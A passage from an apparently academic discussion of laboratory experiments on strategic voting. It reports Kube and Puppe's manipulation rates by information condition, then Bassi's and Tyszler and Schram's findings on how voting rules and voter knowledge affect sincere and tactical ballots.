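| Preferences only, first set of payments | 11% | €3.28 |
| Preferences only, second set | 17% | €2.68 |
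| Preferences and ballots, first set | 50% | €3.61 |
| Preferences and ballots, second set | 52% | €3.53 |

The rates in the last two rows cover only cases where a manipulation was possible. Members who saw the ballots could lie without risk, and those who did always got a better result than they would have by voting honestly. Average earnings are a less exact measure of whether lying helped, because they also depend on how the other members voted.

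Fear of a bad result explains much of the difference. Among informed members who knew only the preferences, 47% put *b* first, either by casting the cautious ballot or by copying the others' combined ranking. They voted against their favourite only to protect their second choice. Counting every dishonest ballot as an attempt to change the result would therefore have greatly exaggerated manipulation. The members' behaviour also fits the earlier finding that a voter may need to know the actual ballots, not just the preferences, to lie safely.

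About a quarter of the uninformed members also misreported their preferences. To test whether they were trying to obstruct an informed member, Kube and Puppe ran another experiment with 96 people in which nobody had extra information. The rate of honest voting among players in the same two roles hardly changed, from 75% to 73%. Some participants' comments suggested that, having come to take part, they found it hard to just report their preferences.

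Other experiments show that strategic voting also depends on the voting rule. In *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, Bassi (2015) compares plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. Under plurality, voters were most likely to cast a best response, meaning the optimal vote given what the others did, and also most likely to vote sincerely. The two go together because an optimal plurality vote is often sincere, as in Japan. Borda had the opposite result. In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram find that strategic voting under plurality also depends on what voters know about each other's preferences.

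Manipulation in real elections could exceed the rate of about 50% that Kube and Puppe found, although they suggest this is an upper limit because real elections are more complicated. Their participants played the informed role only once, for a gain of €1.50, and did not learn any results until the end. In a real election, voters can learn from earlier results, and parties can work out the best ballot for them. Voters may still refuse to follow such advice. Berker and colleagues mention Australian parties whose supporters punished them for recommending tactical rankings under instant runoff.
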